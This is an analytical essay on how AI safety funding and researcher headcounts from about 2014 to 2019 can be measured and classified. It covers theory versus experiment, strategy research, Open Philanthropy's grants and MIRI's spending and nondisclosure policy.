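| Treatment | Theory | Empirical | Unclassified |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Including all of OpenAI's $30m** | | | |
| General support and training left unclassified | 0% | 8% | 92% |
| MIRI counted as theory, OpenAI as empirical | 9% | 72% | 19% |
| The same, with the 2019 fellows as empirical | 9% | 77% | 14% |
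| **Excluding OpenAI** | | | |
| General support and training left unclassified | 0% | 21% | 79% |
| MIRI counted as theory | 26% | 21% | 53% |
| The same, with the 2019 fellows as empirical | 26% | 35% | 39% |

Without OpenAI, counting the 2019 fellows as empirical is enough to put experiment ahead of theory. Theory's share could also be much higher than 26%. It would be 79% if all the work by CHAI and the trainees was theoretical, though CHAI's plans make that hard to believe. Several MIRI and machine learning grants are also missing, so the smaller grants don't show which side received more.

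General support should first go in its own row, as in the grant table. A second estimate can then assign it to theory or experiment according to each recipient's work, with evidence for each assignment. Counting MIRI's general support as theory while leaving OpenAI's unclassified would make theory look larger because MIRI's research was easier to describe. Assigning all of OpenAI's money to experiment would overstate experiment by even more.

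Some training money may not belong in a technical comparison. Open Philanthropy's *Our AI governance grantmaking so far* mentions scholarships as one way the organization tried to build the field of AI governance. The piece also lists all the grants made at least partly for governance reasons, so a coder can check each training grant against the list before adding it to the technical total.

### The mix the staff wanted

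Karnofsky and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risks, preferred safety research closely tied to machine learning. Their views are clearest in Open Philanthropy's explanation of its 2016 grant to MIRI, which mainly gives their opinions and those of their colleague Nick Beckstead. They made the grant despite strong reservations about agent foundations. Their intuition, which their technical advisers shared, was that the most promising safety research would be "closely coupled with cutting-edge capabilities research". They added that it remained to be seen what safety work the top laboratories would produce.

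They still saw reasons to fund theory. In the same explanation, they said that supporting MIRI could increase the diversity of problems and approaches in the field. They also thought MIRI's research would attract less money from traditional sources than most other work they could support. A funder might therefore give money to theory because others wouldn't, even if it thought experiments were more promising.

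The priorities for 2017 were similar. Open Philanthropy's main aims included more high-quality technical safety research and more people who knew a lot about both machine learning and the risks of advanced AI. The second aim favours machine learning researchers but not necessarily experiments, since these researchers can also write proofs. At OpenAI, Karnofsky planned to argue for alignment research where there was promising work to do, along with policy analysis and high-quality basic research. None of these statements sets a target share for theory or experiment.

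*Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, a later account by Berger and Oehlsen, says that Open Philanthropy's early work focused on academic research, policy institutions and training, and that it gave grantees a lot of freedom and funded many who disagreed about the risks. The grants to Berkeley, Montreal, CSET and the fellows fit this description well. The summary omits the OpenAI grant, which made up 30% of the known commitments, so it is a better guide to the funder's general approach than to where most of the money went.

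The sums also depended on how much money each group could use. Bengio told Open Philanthropy that he could productively spend another $400,000 a year on AI safety research, and it gave him the full amount for four years. Pineau and Precup received the $200,000 a year they had estimated for themselves. The Montreal grant therefore totaled $600,000 a year, while the 2017 grant to MIRI provided $1.25 million a year. By Open Philanthropy's account, the Montreal grant was no larger because the researchers could not have used more, so its size is poor evidence that the funder preferred theory.

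## Separating strategy and forecasting from technical research

Strategy research is about when advanced AI might arrive, who will build it and what governments should do about it. Hardly any of it involves training a machine learning system, and its conclusions rest on argument, so someone sorting research into only theory and experiment will put most of it under theory. But the critics' complaint is about how researchers studied AI systems, and policy analysts would not have been running experiments on neural networks in any case.

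Counting strategy as theory can also make it look certain that theory received more money than experiment when it isn't. By Farquhar's figures for 2016, theory received $1.84 million and experiment $1.65 million, but another $1.17 million in grants was unclassified, so either could have received more. Adding the $1.50 million for strategy brings theory to $3.34 million, which is more than experiment would have received even if every unclassified grant had paid for experiments.

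### Strategy's share of spending

| | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| FHI's core budget | $0.80m | $0.80m | $0.70m |
| Strategic AI Research Centre | none | $0.13m | $0.50m |
| Other strategy projects | none | none | $0.30m |
| **All strategy** | **$0.80m** | **$0.93m** | **$1.50m** |
| All AI safety spending | $1.75m | $3.28m | $6.56m |
| **Strategy's share** | **46%** | **28%** | **23%** |

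Strategy spending nearly doubled in two years, but its share halved because technical spending rose about fivefold. FHI's core budget did not grow. Most of the new money came through FLI, whose grants paid for the Strategic AI Research Centre and nearly all the small projects. By 2016 those grants made up about half of strategy spending.

In his write-up for AI Impacts, Farquhar concluded that non-technical funding had not kept up with the growth of the field. He thought this was probably because it was less clear how to train people for strategy than for technical work, and he suggested setting up a master's or PhD course. Otherwise, he expected gaps later in areas such as guidance for policymakers and communication between safety researchers and the rest of the AI field.

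His table supports this for strategy, where spending grew 61% in 2016 while spending on technical research grew 98%. The case is weaker for non-technical work as a whole, which also includes ethics, outreach and rationality training. Its spending and the field's total both roughly doubled that year, so its share stayed just under 30%. Farquhar also left out near-term AI policy, which he said many people from outside the AI safety community were moving into, so the lag he found applies only to that community's spending.

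### Strategy inside and outside the denominator

The effect of the denominator is easiest to see in the 2014 figures, where Farquhar lists only MIRI ($0.95 million) under technical research and only FHI ($0.80 million) under strategy.

- Strategy outside the denominator: 0.95 / 0.95 = 100% theory
- Strategy inside the denominator: 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.80) = 54% theory

Both figures are correct. The first is theory's share of technical research, and the second, 54%, is its share of technical and strategy research together. The other 46% all went to strategy and none to experiments, so quoting 54% to show that the field was fairly balanced between theory and experiment would mislead readers.

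The next table does the same for the following two years and also shows the result of counting strategy as theory. It leaves out ethics, outreach and rationality training.

| Theory's share | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strategy outside the denominator | 100% | 70% | 39% |
| Strategy inside, as its own class | 54% | 50% | 30% |
| Strategy inside, counted as theory | 100% | 79% | 54% |

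Theory's share falls by 61 percentage points in two years if the total excludes strategy, but by only 24 points if the total includes strategy as its own category. This choice affects how theoretical the field looks in any one year and how quickly it seems to have turned towards experiments.

Leaving strategy out also means that the result does not depend on how much of FHI's work was about AI. There is good reason to doubt Farquhar's figure for that. According to *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, a history by one of the institute's researchers (Sandberg, 2024), FHI received £0.9 million from the insurer Amlin between 2013 and 2016 for research on systemic risk in insurance. That is a lot for an institute whose whole budget was about $1 million a year. If only $0.40 million of FHI's 2014 spending was on AI, theory's share rises from 54% to 70% when strategy is counted in the total,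 but stays at 100% when strategy is left out.

### What the strategy money paid for

"Racing to the Precipice" (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is representative of FHI's core work. It models several teams competing to build advanced AI, where taking more care means going more slowly. Sandberg summarises the result as showing that a winner-takes-all contest can push teams towards haste. By the rule about evidence, this formal model would be theoretical, like "Logical Induction". But it models the people building AI, and it would apply equally well whether their systems were neural networks or something else.

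The Future of Life Institute's (FLI) largest 2015 grant, $1.5 million, launched the Strategic AI Research Centre, a joint Oxford and Cambridge project. FLI's *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* proposed developing policies that governments and companies could adopt before AI exceeded human abilities in most areas. The centre's best-known output is probably Bostrom's paper on openness, which discusses the strategic effects of AI developers sharing their research.

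The Governance of AI programme grew out of the centre, according to Kumar's *AI Researcher Nick Bostrom* (2016), a page that FLI later updated. Allan Dafoe, a political scientist, launched the programme at FHI in 2017, and it became the institute's largest team before leaving Oxford in 2021. In 2018 it published Jeffrey Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, a report on China's AI strategy and capabilities. Farquhar's figures end too early to include the programme, but they include $20,000 in 2016 for a group that Dafoe was starting at Yale.

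AI Impacts was a tiny organisation that mostly studied when advanced AI might arrive. Grace reported that $8,700 from FHI, together with AI Impacts' FLI grant, would pay for one part-time researcher until September 2016. Open Philanthropy added $32,000 in 2016 and $100,000 in 2018. The organisation's main result was its *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016), which asked machine learning researchers when they expected machines to reach human-level abilities. The typical answer was within a few decades, and respondents also saw some chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction.

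**The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI).** Farquhar puts its 2016 spending on AI work at $40,000. In 2018 it spent about $140,000 in total, including work on nuclear war and asteroids. It had one full-time researcher, Seth Baum. That year Baum and his colleagues published a model that put numbers on the disagreements about AI risk between Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who was less worried.

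Farquhar warned in early 2017 that FHI and the FLI grantees could face a funding cliff when their grants ended in 2018. But Open Philanthropy gave FHI £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million (roughly $17 million) in 2018, according to Sandberg. The 2018 grant was largely for AI safety. Open Philanthropy's other 2018 AI grants with known amounts total only $0.31 million, so most of the apparent collapse in its commitments that year comes from leaving out the FHI grant.

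These grants are a much weaker guide to spending. A large part of the £13.3 million was never spent, because Oxford's philosophy faculty had little capacity to hire and later froze hiring. Spreading the grant evenly over its three-year term would overstate how much strategy research took place.

### Work that is hard to place

FHI did some technical research alongside its strategy work. It hired Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012, but Farquhar counted its whole core budget as strategy. If a quarter of that budget paid for technical theory in 2014, theory's share of the total, including strategy, was 66% instead of 54%.

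The Strategic AI Research Centre is similarly hard to classify. Its proposal was about policy, but the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) said the money was for "policy and technical research". Kumar lists three papers from the centre's first year, including "Safely Interruptible Agents". The centre also funded work with MIRI on decision theory and logical uncertainty, which are part of agent foundations.

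A budget can be a very poor guide to the research it funds. In the simple split of Farquhar's figures, DeepMind's money counts as empirical and FHI's as strategy, so "Safely Interruptible Agents", a well-known theory paper by Orseau of DeepMind and Armstrong of FHI, adds nothing to theory's share.

A rough correction for 2016 would move a third of the centre's spending and a quarter of FHI's core budget to technical theory. Both fractions are guesses. The correction would raise theory's share of technical spending from 39% to 44%. Later years would need a different correction, because FHI was then doing more work with learning systems. In 2018, for example, Sebastian Schulze and Owain Evans published an algorithm for learning when feedback is hard to obtain, and tested it in simulations.

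Two FLI grants that Farquhar counted as strategy may also belong under technical research. Judging by their abstracts, David Parkes's project on the economics of systems with many AIs is theoretical, and Michael Wellman's on AI traders mixes theory and experiment. Moving their $0.14 million to technical research lowers strategy's 2016 share from 23% to 21% and barely changes theory's.

Forecasting is hard to classify for a different reason: it can be empirical without testing whether AI systems are safe. AI Impacts gave respondents randomly chosen subsets of its questions and based its conclusions on their answers. The survey is therefore empirical in the ordinary sense, and also by the rule about evidence, since its main claim rests on data. But the data are people's opinions, and the survey did not test any AI system. "AI and Compute" (2018), by Dario Amodei and Danny Hernandez of OpenAI,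 found that the computing power used in the largest AI projects was doubling every three to four months. It measured a trend in machine learning, but not whether the systems were safe.

The coder should therefore classify a project first by its subject and then by the kind of evidence it uses. A survey or a study of computing trends goes under strategy, whoever did it. This rule has almost no effect on the funding totals, because AI Impacts accounted for only about $20,000 in 2016. It could matter more for citations, since the AI Impacts survey is one of the most cited works on this list. The survey could also be counted twice, because Dafoe and Evans worked on it with AI Impacts and FHI includes it in its own history.

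### CSET

Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to CSET was larger than all the spending Farquhar had counted since 2014. It came to $11 million a year, more than the whole field spent in 2016 and about seven times what strategy research received that year.

Adding $11 million for strategy to Farquhar's 2017 forecast of $9.09 million, which leaves out CFAR, raises strategy's share of the total from 24% to 65% and lowers theory's from 23% to 10%, even though funding for technical research is unchanged. Among Open Philanthropy's AI grants with known amounts, CSET accounts for 93% of the money committed in 2019. Spreading each grant over its term lowers CSET's share for 2019 to 44%, because that year's total then includes instalments of earlier grants, such as the one to OpenAI. Both percentages are upper limits because some grant amounts are missing.

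CSET can be counted as AI safety mainly because of why Open Philanthropy funded it. The grant came from Open Philanthropy's programme on risks from advanced AI. Open Philanthropy worried that national security officials cared too much about staying ahead in technology and too little about accidents and arms races, and it thought good advice could correct this. It also believed CSET's director, Jason Matheny, was unusually attentive to the risks of new technologies. Preventing a reckless race to build AI was also a central concern of FHI's strategy work, so it would be odd to count "Racing to the Precipice" as AI safety but not CSET, which was funded partly to address the same worry.

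However, the narrow boundary depends on the stated aims of the people doing the work, and CSET did not mention reducing risks from advanced AI in its three main goals. These were to assess technological developments around the world, to write reports and briefings for policymakers, and to train people for policy jobs. Georgetown University's *Largest U.S. Center on Artificial Intelligence Policy Comes to Georgetown* likewise describes a centre for analysing what AI and other new technologies mean for national security. Farquhar would probably have excluded much of CSET's work as near-term policy.

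A total that counts all of CSET's funding also includes money from funders with other aims. In November 2019, CSET received $2 million for research on AI and cybersecurity, according to the Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*. Accident risk was one of that programme's four topics, and two of the others were attack and defence in cyber operations.

The arguments for counting CSET seem stronger than those against if the aim is to measure what Open Philanthropy was trying to achieve, but weaker if the aim is to measure what AI safety researchers did. A total for the field should give figures with and without CSET. By 2019, counting strategy work could inflate the figure for experiments as well as the figure for theory. CSET had a data science team, and one of its later reports sorted thousands of AI safety papers into clusters. Anyone who classified all research based on data as empirical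 could therefore count CSET's $55 million as spending on experiments, which it did not fund.

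## Measuring MIRI's share before and after its 2018 nondisclosure policy

MIRI is the largest theoretical item in the field's spending once strategy research is excluded, so an error in its figures changes theory's share more than an error anywhere else. Its total expenses are easy to check because, as an American charity, it must file a tax return, Form 990, every year. The kind of research those expenses paid for is harder to determine, especially after MIRI began keeping most of its results private.

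### Expenses and share of the field

MIRI's expenses below come from ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc*, a page that collects the institute's tax filings. The field totals for 2014–2017 are Farquhar's, and the 2019 total is 80,000 Hours' estimate.

| | MIRI's expenses | Farquhar's figure for MIRI | Field total | MIRI's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $947,787 | $0.95m | $1.75m | 54% |
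| 2015 | $1,652,563 | $1.65m | $3.28m | 50% |
| 2016 | $1,764,736 | $1.75m | $6.56m | 27% |
| 2017 | $2,123,167 | $2.00m (forecast) | $9.09m (forecast) | 23% |
| 2018 | $3,660,550 | none | none | – |
| 2019 | $6,050,067 | none | about $40m | 10–15% |

Farquhar's figures for 2014–2016 are all within 1% of those in the filings. The filings also confirm that he counted MIRI's FLI grant twice, because his 2016 total for MIRI's technical work, $1.84 million, is more than all of MIRI's spending that year. Removing the extra $90,000 leaves MIRI's share at 27%.

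The 2019 share is a range because the $40 million is mostly a three-year average. MIRI's 2019 expenses were 15% of the $40 million, while its average expenses for 2017–2019 were $3.94 million, or 10%. Neither percentage is really comparable with the earlier rows, because those include the companies' safety teams and the $40 million does not.

MIRI's share of the field halved between 2014 and 2016, but its spending grew quickly afterwards. It spent $16.2 million from 2014 to 2019, 60% of it in the last two years.

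MIRI's annual reviews give slightly different amounts from its filings. *2018 in review* (2019) puts that year's spending at just over $3.75 million, about $90,000 above the filing. In it, MIRI warned readers to expect such a gap, because formal accounts treat an office renovation as an asset that loses value over several years. The filings are better for comparing years, though the reviews show more clearly what the money bought.

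Donations would be a poor measure of MIRI's share because they did not track its spending. MIRI's *2017 in review* (2018) reports that the institute raised $5.85 million in 2017, about 42% of it in cryptocurrency, during a boom in cryptocurrency prices. It spent little more than a third of that in the same year. In 2019 it spent $1.3 million more than it took in.

### Outreach and operations

The figures so far count all of MIRI's spending as theory. Some of it clearly paid for other things, but the summary of the filings doesn't separate research from other spending. It does show that pay made up 53% of expenses in 2019, but that includes staff who did no research. MIRI (2018) named five people in operations in a staff update, including an office manager and a "head of growth" who worked on recruiting and fundraising.

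I would keep operations costs in MIRI's figure. Farquhar's figure of $300,000 for a researcher at a company also includes overheads, so removing them only from MIRI's would unfairly make theory look cheaper than experiment.

MIRI's outreach in 2017 included publishing *Inadequate Equilibria*, a book by Yudkowsky on when a person can expect to do better than established institutions. In 2018 it began to release a new edition of his essays on rationality and ran eight workshops for programmers who were curious about AI risk. MIRI didn't publish the cost of any of these. It did give some other costs for 2018: about $170,000 for interns, $54,000 for retraining grants and about $300,000 for a new office. Together these were 14% of its spending, but the interns did some research and the office was overhead.

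Even a small correction matters for 2016, when MIRI's $1.76 million was only slightly more than the $1.65 million spent on experiments, according to Farquhar's figures. If more than 6.5% of MIRI's money went to outreach, MIRI spent less on theory than the field spent on experiments. MIRI could easily have spent that much on outreach. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's executive director, planned to split their time between research and expository writing, according to a strategy update by MIRI (2016). If they split it evenly, the writing share of their salaries alone would be about 5% of MIRI's expenses, although Yudkowsky was writing about alignment theory, which could be counted as conceptual research.

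The correction to DeepMind's figures is much larger. If DeepMind spent $0.40 million in 2016 rather than $1.00 million, outreach would have to take 40% of MIRI's budget before spending on experiments exceeded spending on MIRI's research.

### The 2016 machine learning agenda

In May 2016 MIRI announced that half its research team (Jessica Taylor, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch) would work mainly on a new question for at least a year: what if techniques like the machine learning of the day led to AI as general as human intelligence (MIRI, 2016)? *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2016) surveyed eight research areas for this agenda.

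One of the eight problems was to build a classifier that detects when its training data are ambiguous. For example, if every training picture of a tank has a cloudy sky and every picture without a tank has a sunny one, the data don't show whether the classifier should identify tanks or clouds. It should therefore ask its operators how to label a picture of a tank in sunshine. Another problem was to train a system on 100 examples of burritos so that it produces ordinary burritos rather than a tiny one that barely qualifies. MIRI also wanted systems that avoid large side effects and have no incentive to prevent their own shutdown.

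The new agenda was a real change of subject, but MIRI never presented it as a turn to experiments. It said that much of the work would improve its "high-level theoretical understanding", and it called the project theoretical again when explaining why machine learning researchers might want to collaborate. Under the rule about evidence, most of the money therefore still belongs under theory, but the new agenda reduces the amount that went to idealized agents. If half of MIRI's spending from May to December 2016 went to the new agenda, that was $0.59 million, leaving about $1.18 million of the year's total for everything else.

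MIRI planned in *New paper* (2016) to keep dividing its time about equally between the two agendas, but the plan didn't last. In its *July 2017 Newsletter* (2017), MIRI announced that Taylor and LaVictoire had left, that four other researchers had joined, and that its priorities had shifted somewhat. MIRI later explained that it had found the machine learning problems "less obviously tractable" than its other work. The departures were also the main reason it spent less than planned in 2017.

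MIRI's own ratings show a similar pattern. Each year it rated its progress from 1 (limited) to 5 (sizable). MIRI's *2017 Updates and Strategy* classed most of the machine learning agenda under error tolerance and value specification. MIRI had predicted a 3 in both areas for 2016 but gave itself a 1 and a 2. It gave itself a 5 in logical uncertainty, a part of agent foundations.

Larks, who reviewed the field's research each year to decide where to donate, had thought MIRI's announced turn towards machine learning was a mistake. In the 2017 review, Larks concluded that the turn was smaller than expected, because most of MIRI's work still looked like agent foundations. This agrees with what MIRI said about the agenda, but Larks could only judge MIRI's public work, and by then MIRI was already withholding some results.

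If the agenda took half of MIRI's money until mid-2017, it cost about $1.1 million, or 7% of MIRI's 2014–2019 spending. The research MIRI began in 2017 affects the totals far more.

### The nondisclosure policy

In November 2018, Soares announced in MIRI's *2018 update* that most of the institute's research would be "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI would keep results internal unless it explicitly decided to release them, usually because it expected a specific safety benefit.

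The reason that attracted the most attention was the risk of speeding up AI. Soares contrasted interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic computes with an upper and a lower bound instead of a single number, which makes a result more trustworthy but no faster to get, so publishing an idea like that is harmless. But people used probability theory to discover much of modern machine learning. Soares thought MIRI's ideas might turn out to be like either one, and that it could take years to find out which.

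Soares put as much weight on how publishing affected the researchers. Some had noticed that they shied away from ideas whose dangers they hadn't yet thought through. At MIRI retreats where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside, people reported thinking more freely. Soares also believed that half-formed ideas were of little use to outsiders. He compared them to Michael Faraday's laboratory notes on electricity and magnetism, which most scientists could safely ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned them into a few equations.

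The hidden work consisted mainly of projects that MIRI had started in 2017. One aim was to find an alternative to gradient descent, the method of many small adjustments that trains neural networks. MIRI wanted a new foundation for optimisation (the search for good solutions) that people could understand from the start. Other projects tried to make parts of thinking transparent, or used software to experiment with particular alignment problems. MIRI hired engineers for this and wrote much of the code in Haskell, a programming language with close ties to mathematical logic. Soares still saw the work as the old problem from a new angle, and wrote that anyone who found logical induction dull would probably find this dull too.

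Some agent foundations research remained public. The main example from 2018 is "Embedded Agency" by Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, which explains why it is hard to describe good reasoning by an agent that is part of the world it reasons about. MIRI also released many short mathematical posts, and Evan Hubinger worked on "Risks from Learned Optimization" as an intern there. But more of MIRI's work stayed private in 2018 than Garrabrant, who led agent foundations, had expected. According to MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), most of its research outside the 2017 projects was also nondisclosed by default.

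In the same post Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed". He and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. He didn't know whether they had carried it out badly, whether the problem was too hard or whether the underlying theory was wrong. Outsiders can't tell either, because they haven't seen the work.

### Spending without papers

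MIRI's nondisclosure policy dates from November 2018, but MIRI said it had been withholding more and more results since early 2017. A before-and-after comparison of its output should therefore split the period at early 2017. Nearly three quarters of MIRI's 2014–2019 spending came in 2017–2019.

MIRI's expenses more than tripled between 2016 and 2019, while its published papers became scarce. Suppose that MIRI had published ten papers in 2016 and two in 2019 (these counts are invented). Each paper would have cost about $176,000 in 2016 and $3 million in 2019. Multiplying the two 2019 papers by the 2016 cost per paper would give an estimate of about $350,000 for MIRI's 2019 spending, or 6% of the true figure.

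The count also depends on what qualifies as a paper. MIRI's review of 2018 lists roughly 30 public write-ups, nearly all of them proofs or conceptual arguments and most of them forum posts. Larks, who gave credit mainly for finished papers, found that MIRI had published "essentially nothing" that year apart from a few exceptions. MIRI therefore looks like a productive theoretical group if forum posts are counted, but barely appears in the data if they are excluded. Neither count shows much about the undisclosed work, because MIRI has warned that its public research is unrepresentative of the whole.

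It isn't clear that the hidden work was theoretical. Like Ramana Kumar's FLI project, it may have involved software that did not learn from data, since MIRI said it wasn't particularly focused on deep neural networks. But MIRI described some of the projects as experiments, and a new method of optimisation could well involve systems that learn. I would leave the hidden projects unclassified.

MIRI called the 2017 projects its largest focus of those years but never gave a percentage. The next table therefore shows results for several assumed percentages, with the rest of MIRI's spending counted as theory.

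| Share of spending on the 2017 projects | Theory in 2018 | Theory in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| None, or all of it theoretical | $3.66m | $6.05m |
| One half, unclassified | $1.83m | $3.03m |
| Three quarters, unclassified | $0.92m | $1.51m |

MIRI's known theoretical spending would have fallen below its 2016 level in 2019 only if the new projects took more than 71% of the money that year. So it is quite possible that MIRI spent more on agent foundations in 2019 than ever before, even as it published less and shifted its focus to other work.

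Some of the growth in MIRI's spending reflects higher pay, though. MIRI raised several salaries in 2018 because they were well below market rates, and it began to compete for software engineers. Its best-paid employee received $122,490 in 2016 and $428,513 in 2019. The amount of work therefore probably grew less than spending.

### Donors who could not read the research

Larks found the policy very awkward. If the secrecy was necessary, donors shouldn't push MIRI to reveal dangerous ideas in exchange for funding. But a group that keeps its research secret might have found nothing, or might enjoy believing that it has exciting secrets. Larks also worried that hiding the best work would make the field look unproductive to people who might join it. One solution would be for large donors to read the research in confidence and vouch for it, but Larks didn't know of any such arrangement at MIRI.

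MIRI conceded most of this in advance. Soares wrote that the policy would make it harder to recruit researchers, get useful criticism, and attract money, because prospective donors would have less information. He expected these drawbacks to be substantial but thought they were worth accepting, because money was less scarce than before and he expected research to go faster. Larks also credited MIRI with being generous with its time in explaining what it was doing.

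Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, was more relaxed, and told Axios (*Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent*, 2018) that MIRI's policy seemed useful, if only because the community would see what happened. OpenAI's charter already said it expected to publish less in future for safety and security reasons. If company laboratories also held back safety results, a count of papers would understate experimental work too, by an unknown amount.

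Donations to MIRI fell by 18% in 2019, the first full year after the announcement. This is weak evidence that secrecy deterred donors, because cryptocurrency gifts had already dropped by $1.2 million in 2018.

### Open Philanthropy's assessment and later grants

Outsiders found MIRI's research hard to judge even when they could read it. Before its first grant to MIRI in 2016, Open Philanthropy asked MIRI for five of its best recent results, all from agent foundations. Four technical advisers and eight outside academics took part in the review, and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda. Open Philanthropy didn't send the fifth result, which became "Logical Induction", to outside reviewers because MIRI hadn't written it up and wanted it kept confidential.

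The reviewers mostly found the papers technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy compared the total output to what a bright, unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers strongly agreed that the research was especially unlikely to help if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. One paper, by Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, impressed its outside reviewer.

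MIRI spent roughly $2.5 million in the 18 months that the five results came from, but those results are a poor measure of what the money produced. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, so the sample left out much of what MIRI did. MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would probably be unimpressed without much longer discussions, whether or not it had made real progress. If that is right, a poor review is weak evidence about the research, though it also means that MIRI had no easy way to persuade a sceptic.

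Open Philanthropy turned down the larger option, $1.5 million a year for two years, and gave $500,000. Part of that was meant to recognise MIRI's early role in explaining the alignment problem and to compensate its staff for the time the review had taken, rather than to fund new research. Dewey and his colleague Nick Beckstead, who had investigated the grant, also recommended MIRI to individual donors that winter, according to the fundraising post *MIRI update and fundraising case*.

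Open Philanthropy expected that renewing its grant two years later would require a stronger case for agent foundations, impressive results from the machine learning agenda or some other good effect. It renewed sooner, in October 2017, with a $3.75 million grant that gave MIRI two and a half times as much per year as before. The machine learning agenda is very unlikely to have been the reason, because two of its three main researchers had already left. Larks attributed the grant largely to one reviewer who was impressed by "Logical Induction".

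MIRI received $1.25 million of this grant in each of 2017 and 2018, which supports spreading the grant evenly over its term. Those payments equalled 59% of its expenses in 2017 but only 34% in 2018, so other donors paid for much of the expansion. In 2020 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $4.38 million, well over half of the donations it received that year. By December MIRI was telling its supporters that the main project behind the expansion had not worked.

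## Counting full-time technical researchers

MIRI's spending grew after 2016 partly because of higher pay, which a count of researchers leaves out. But nobody kept a register of AI safety researchers in the 2010s, so a headcount has to draw on outsiders' estimates, lists of names and the author lists of papers, and these give different totals.

### Rules for the count

The first choice is whether to count researchers on a single date or average over the year. A count on 31 December shows how large a group had become, and is better for finding when one group overtook another. An average shows how much work the group did over the year, so it is the right figure to compare with a year's spending. For example, a team with one researcher all year and three more who joined on 1 December has a year-end count of 4, but an average of 1 + 3/12 = 1.25 full-time equivalents (FTE). DeepMind's safety team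 in 2016 was much like this.

"Full time" should mean full time on safety. Someone with a full-time job who spends half the week on safety counts as half a researcher. Stephen McAleese's *Estimating the Current and Future Number of AI Safety Researchers* (2022) similarly counts two people who each work 20 hours a week as one researcher.

Doctoral students should be listed separately because some counts include them and others don't. The first two classes of Open Philanthropy's AI fellowship had seven and eight members, according to *Timeline of AI safety*. Counting all 15 as researchers would add more people than MIRI and the three company teams had combined at the end of 2016. A fair rule is to count each student as a fraction of a researcher, equal to the share of their research that falls within the narrow boundary.

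McAleese counts engineers as researchers. Leaving them out would mostly shrink the experimental side, since theorists rarely need engineers. An engineer should count if they build or run safety experiments, and should be counted at the organisation where that work happens. In January 2019 Open Philanthropy gave BERI $250,000 to hire machine learning engineers for its work with CHAI. A count based on both organisations' staff lists could include these engineers twice or miss them.

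Part-time academics cause the same problem on a larger scale. AI Watch, Issa Rice's online database of people in AI safety, lists Stuart Russell under seven organisations and Paul Christiano under ten. Each person should count once, with their time divided among employers if necessary.

### The field at the end of 2016

Farquhar's figures for AI Impacts are the best starting point. He listed seven research fellows at MIRI and three to four full-time equivalents at DeepMind, though DeepMind had not confirmed its figure.

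His range of 0.5 to 1.5 FTE for OpenAI and Google Brain could apply to each company or to both combined, but his budget notes assume 1.5 at OpenAI and 0.5 at Google Brain. The OpenAI note is a guess, marked with a question mark, and gives two people's initials, which fit Paul Christiano (full time) and Dario Amodei (half time). On this reading, the three companies together had five to six FTE, and adding MIRI brings the total to 12 or 13.

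This count leaves out most academics. Farquhar's spreadsheet lists 20 technical projects outside MIRI that FLI funded, and they spent about $58,000 each in 2016. If each project paid for half a full-time researcher, together they add 10 FTE and bring the total to 22 or 23. A different assumption about staffing per project would hardly affect the balance between theory and experiment, because six of the projects were theoretical and seven were empirical.

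### Later estimates

Writing for 80,000 Hours in 2017, Wiblin estimated that fewer than 100 people in the world were working on how to make AI safe, including those doing strategy research. *New 80,000 Hours estimate of the number of people working on reducing AI risk*, a later count, put about three quarters of the people it counted in technical research. If the proportion was the same in 2017, fewer than about 75 people were doing technical research that year.

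Benjamin Todd, a co-founder of 80,000 Hours, gave a much lower figure when looking back in 2022. McAleese quotes him as saying that the technical field had grown from about 30 researchers in 2017 to about 100. Todd got the second figure by multiplying ten groups by ten people. If the field grew steadily between those years, it grew 27% a year and had just under 50 researchers in 2019. McAleese also cites a Vox article that put the number of people working full time on technical safety at about 50 in 2020.

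*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* counted 94 people who had posted on the Alignment Forum, a site for technical discussion, since late 2018, 37 of whom were believed to work full time. It also counted about 110 researchers in Larks's review of 2019. The first count leaves out company researchers who never posted on the forum. The second gives a co-author who spent a month on one paper the same weight as someone who worked on safety all year.

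AI Watch does not give a reliable count of full-time technical researchers. Rice began it in October 2017 with no firm criteria for inclusion, and he added office managers as well as researchers. By June 2024 it listed 185 people under MIRI, including the investor Peter Thiel and the futurist Ray Kurzweil, and 363 under OpenAI, most of whom did not work on safety. Of its 9,061 positions, 68% have no end date and only 49 are labelled "technical research". The database is useful for finding names and affiliations, but the coder then has to date them from archived team pages, which are also incomplete because most organisations leave interns off them.

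McAleese instead estimated how many technical researchers each organisation had in 2022, about 300 in all, and assumed that each had grown linearly from zero at its founding. He then fitted a curve to the yearly totals. The curve rises 28% a year and passes through about 200 in 2022. At that growth rate, there would have been 58 researchers in 2017 if there were 200 in 2022, or 87 if there were 300.

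These figures for past years are calculated rather than observed. The same growth rate implies 28 to 42 technical researchers in 2014, when MIRI was the only organisation with a technical budget in Farquhar's data. DeepMind's figures show how easily the method goes wrong. McAleese first put its safety team at 5 people in 2022, then changed this to 10 after readers responded. The straight line from DeepMind's founding in 2010 then gives it 5 safety researchers in 2016. In 2025 he updated the list and put DeepMind at 30, which by the same rule raises the 2016 figure to 12, although nothing about 2016 had changed.

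The 2025 list has 70 technical organisations. Applying the straight-line rule to all of them gives about 35 researchers in 2017 and 57 in 2019, which is closer to the other estimates. Some of the list's dates are doubtful, though. It gives 2016 as the start of Jacob Steinhardt's research group, three years before Open Philanthropy's grant for the group's students.

| Date | Estimate | What it counts | Source |
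|---|---|---|---|
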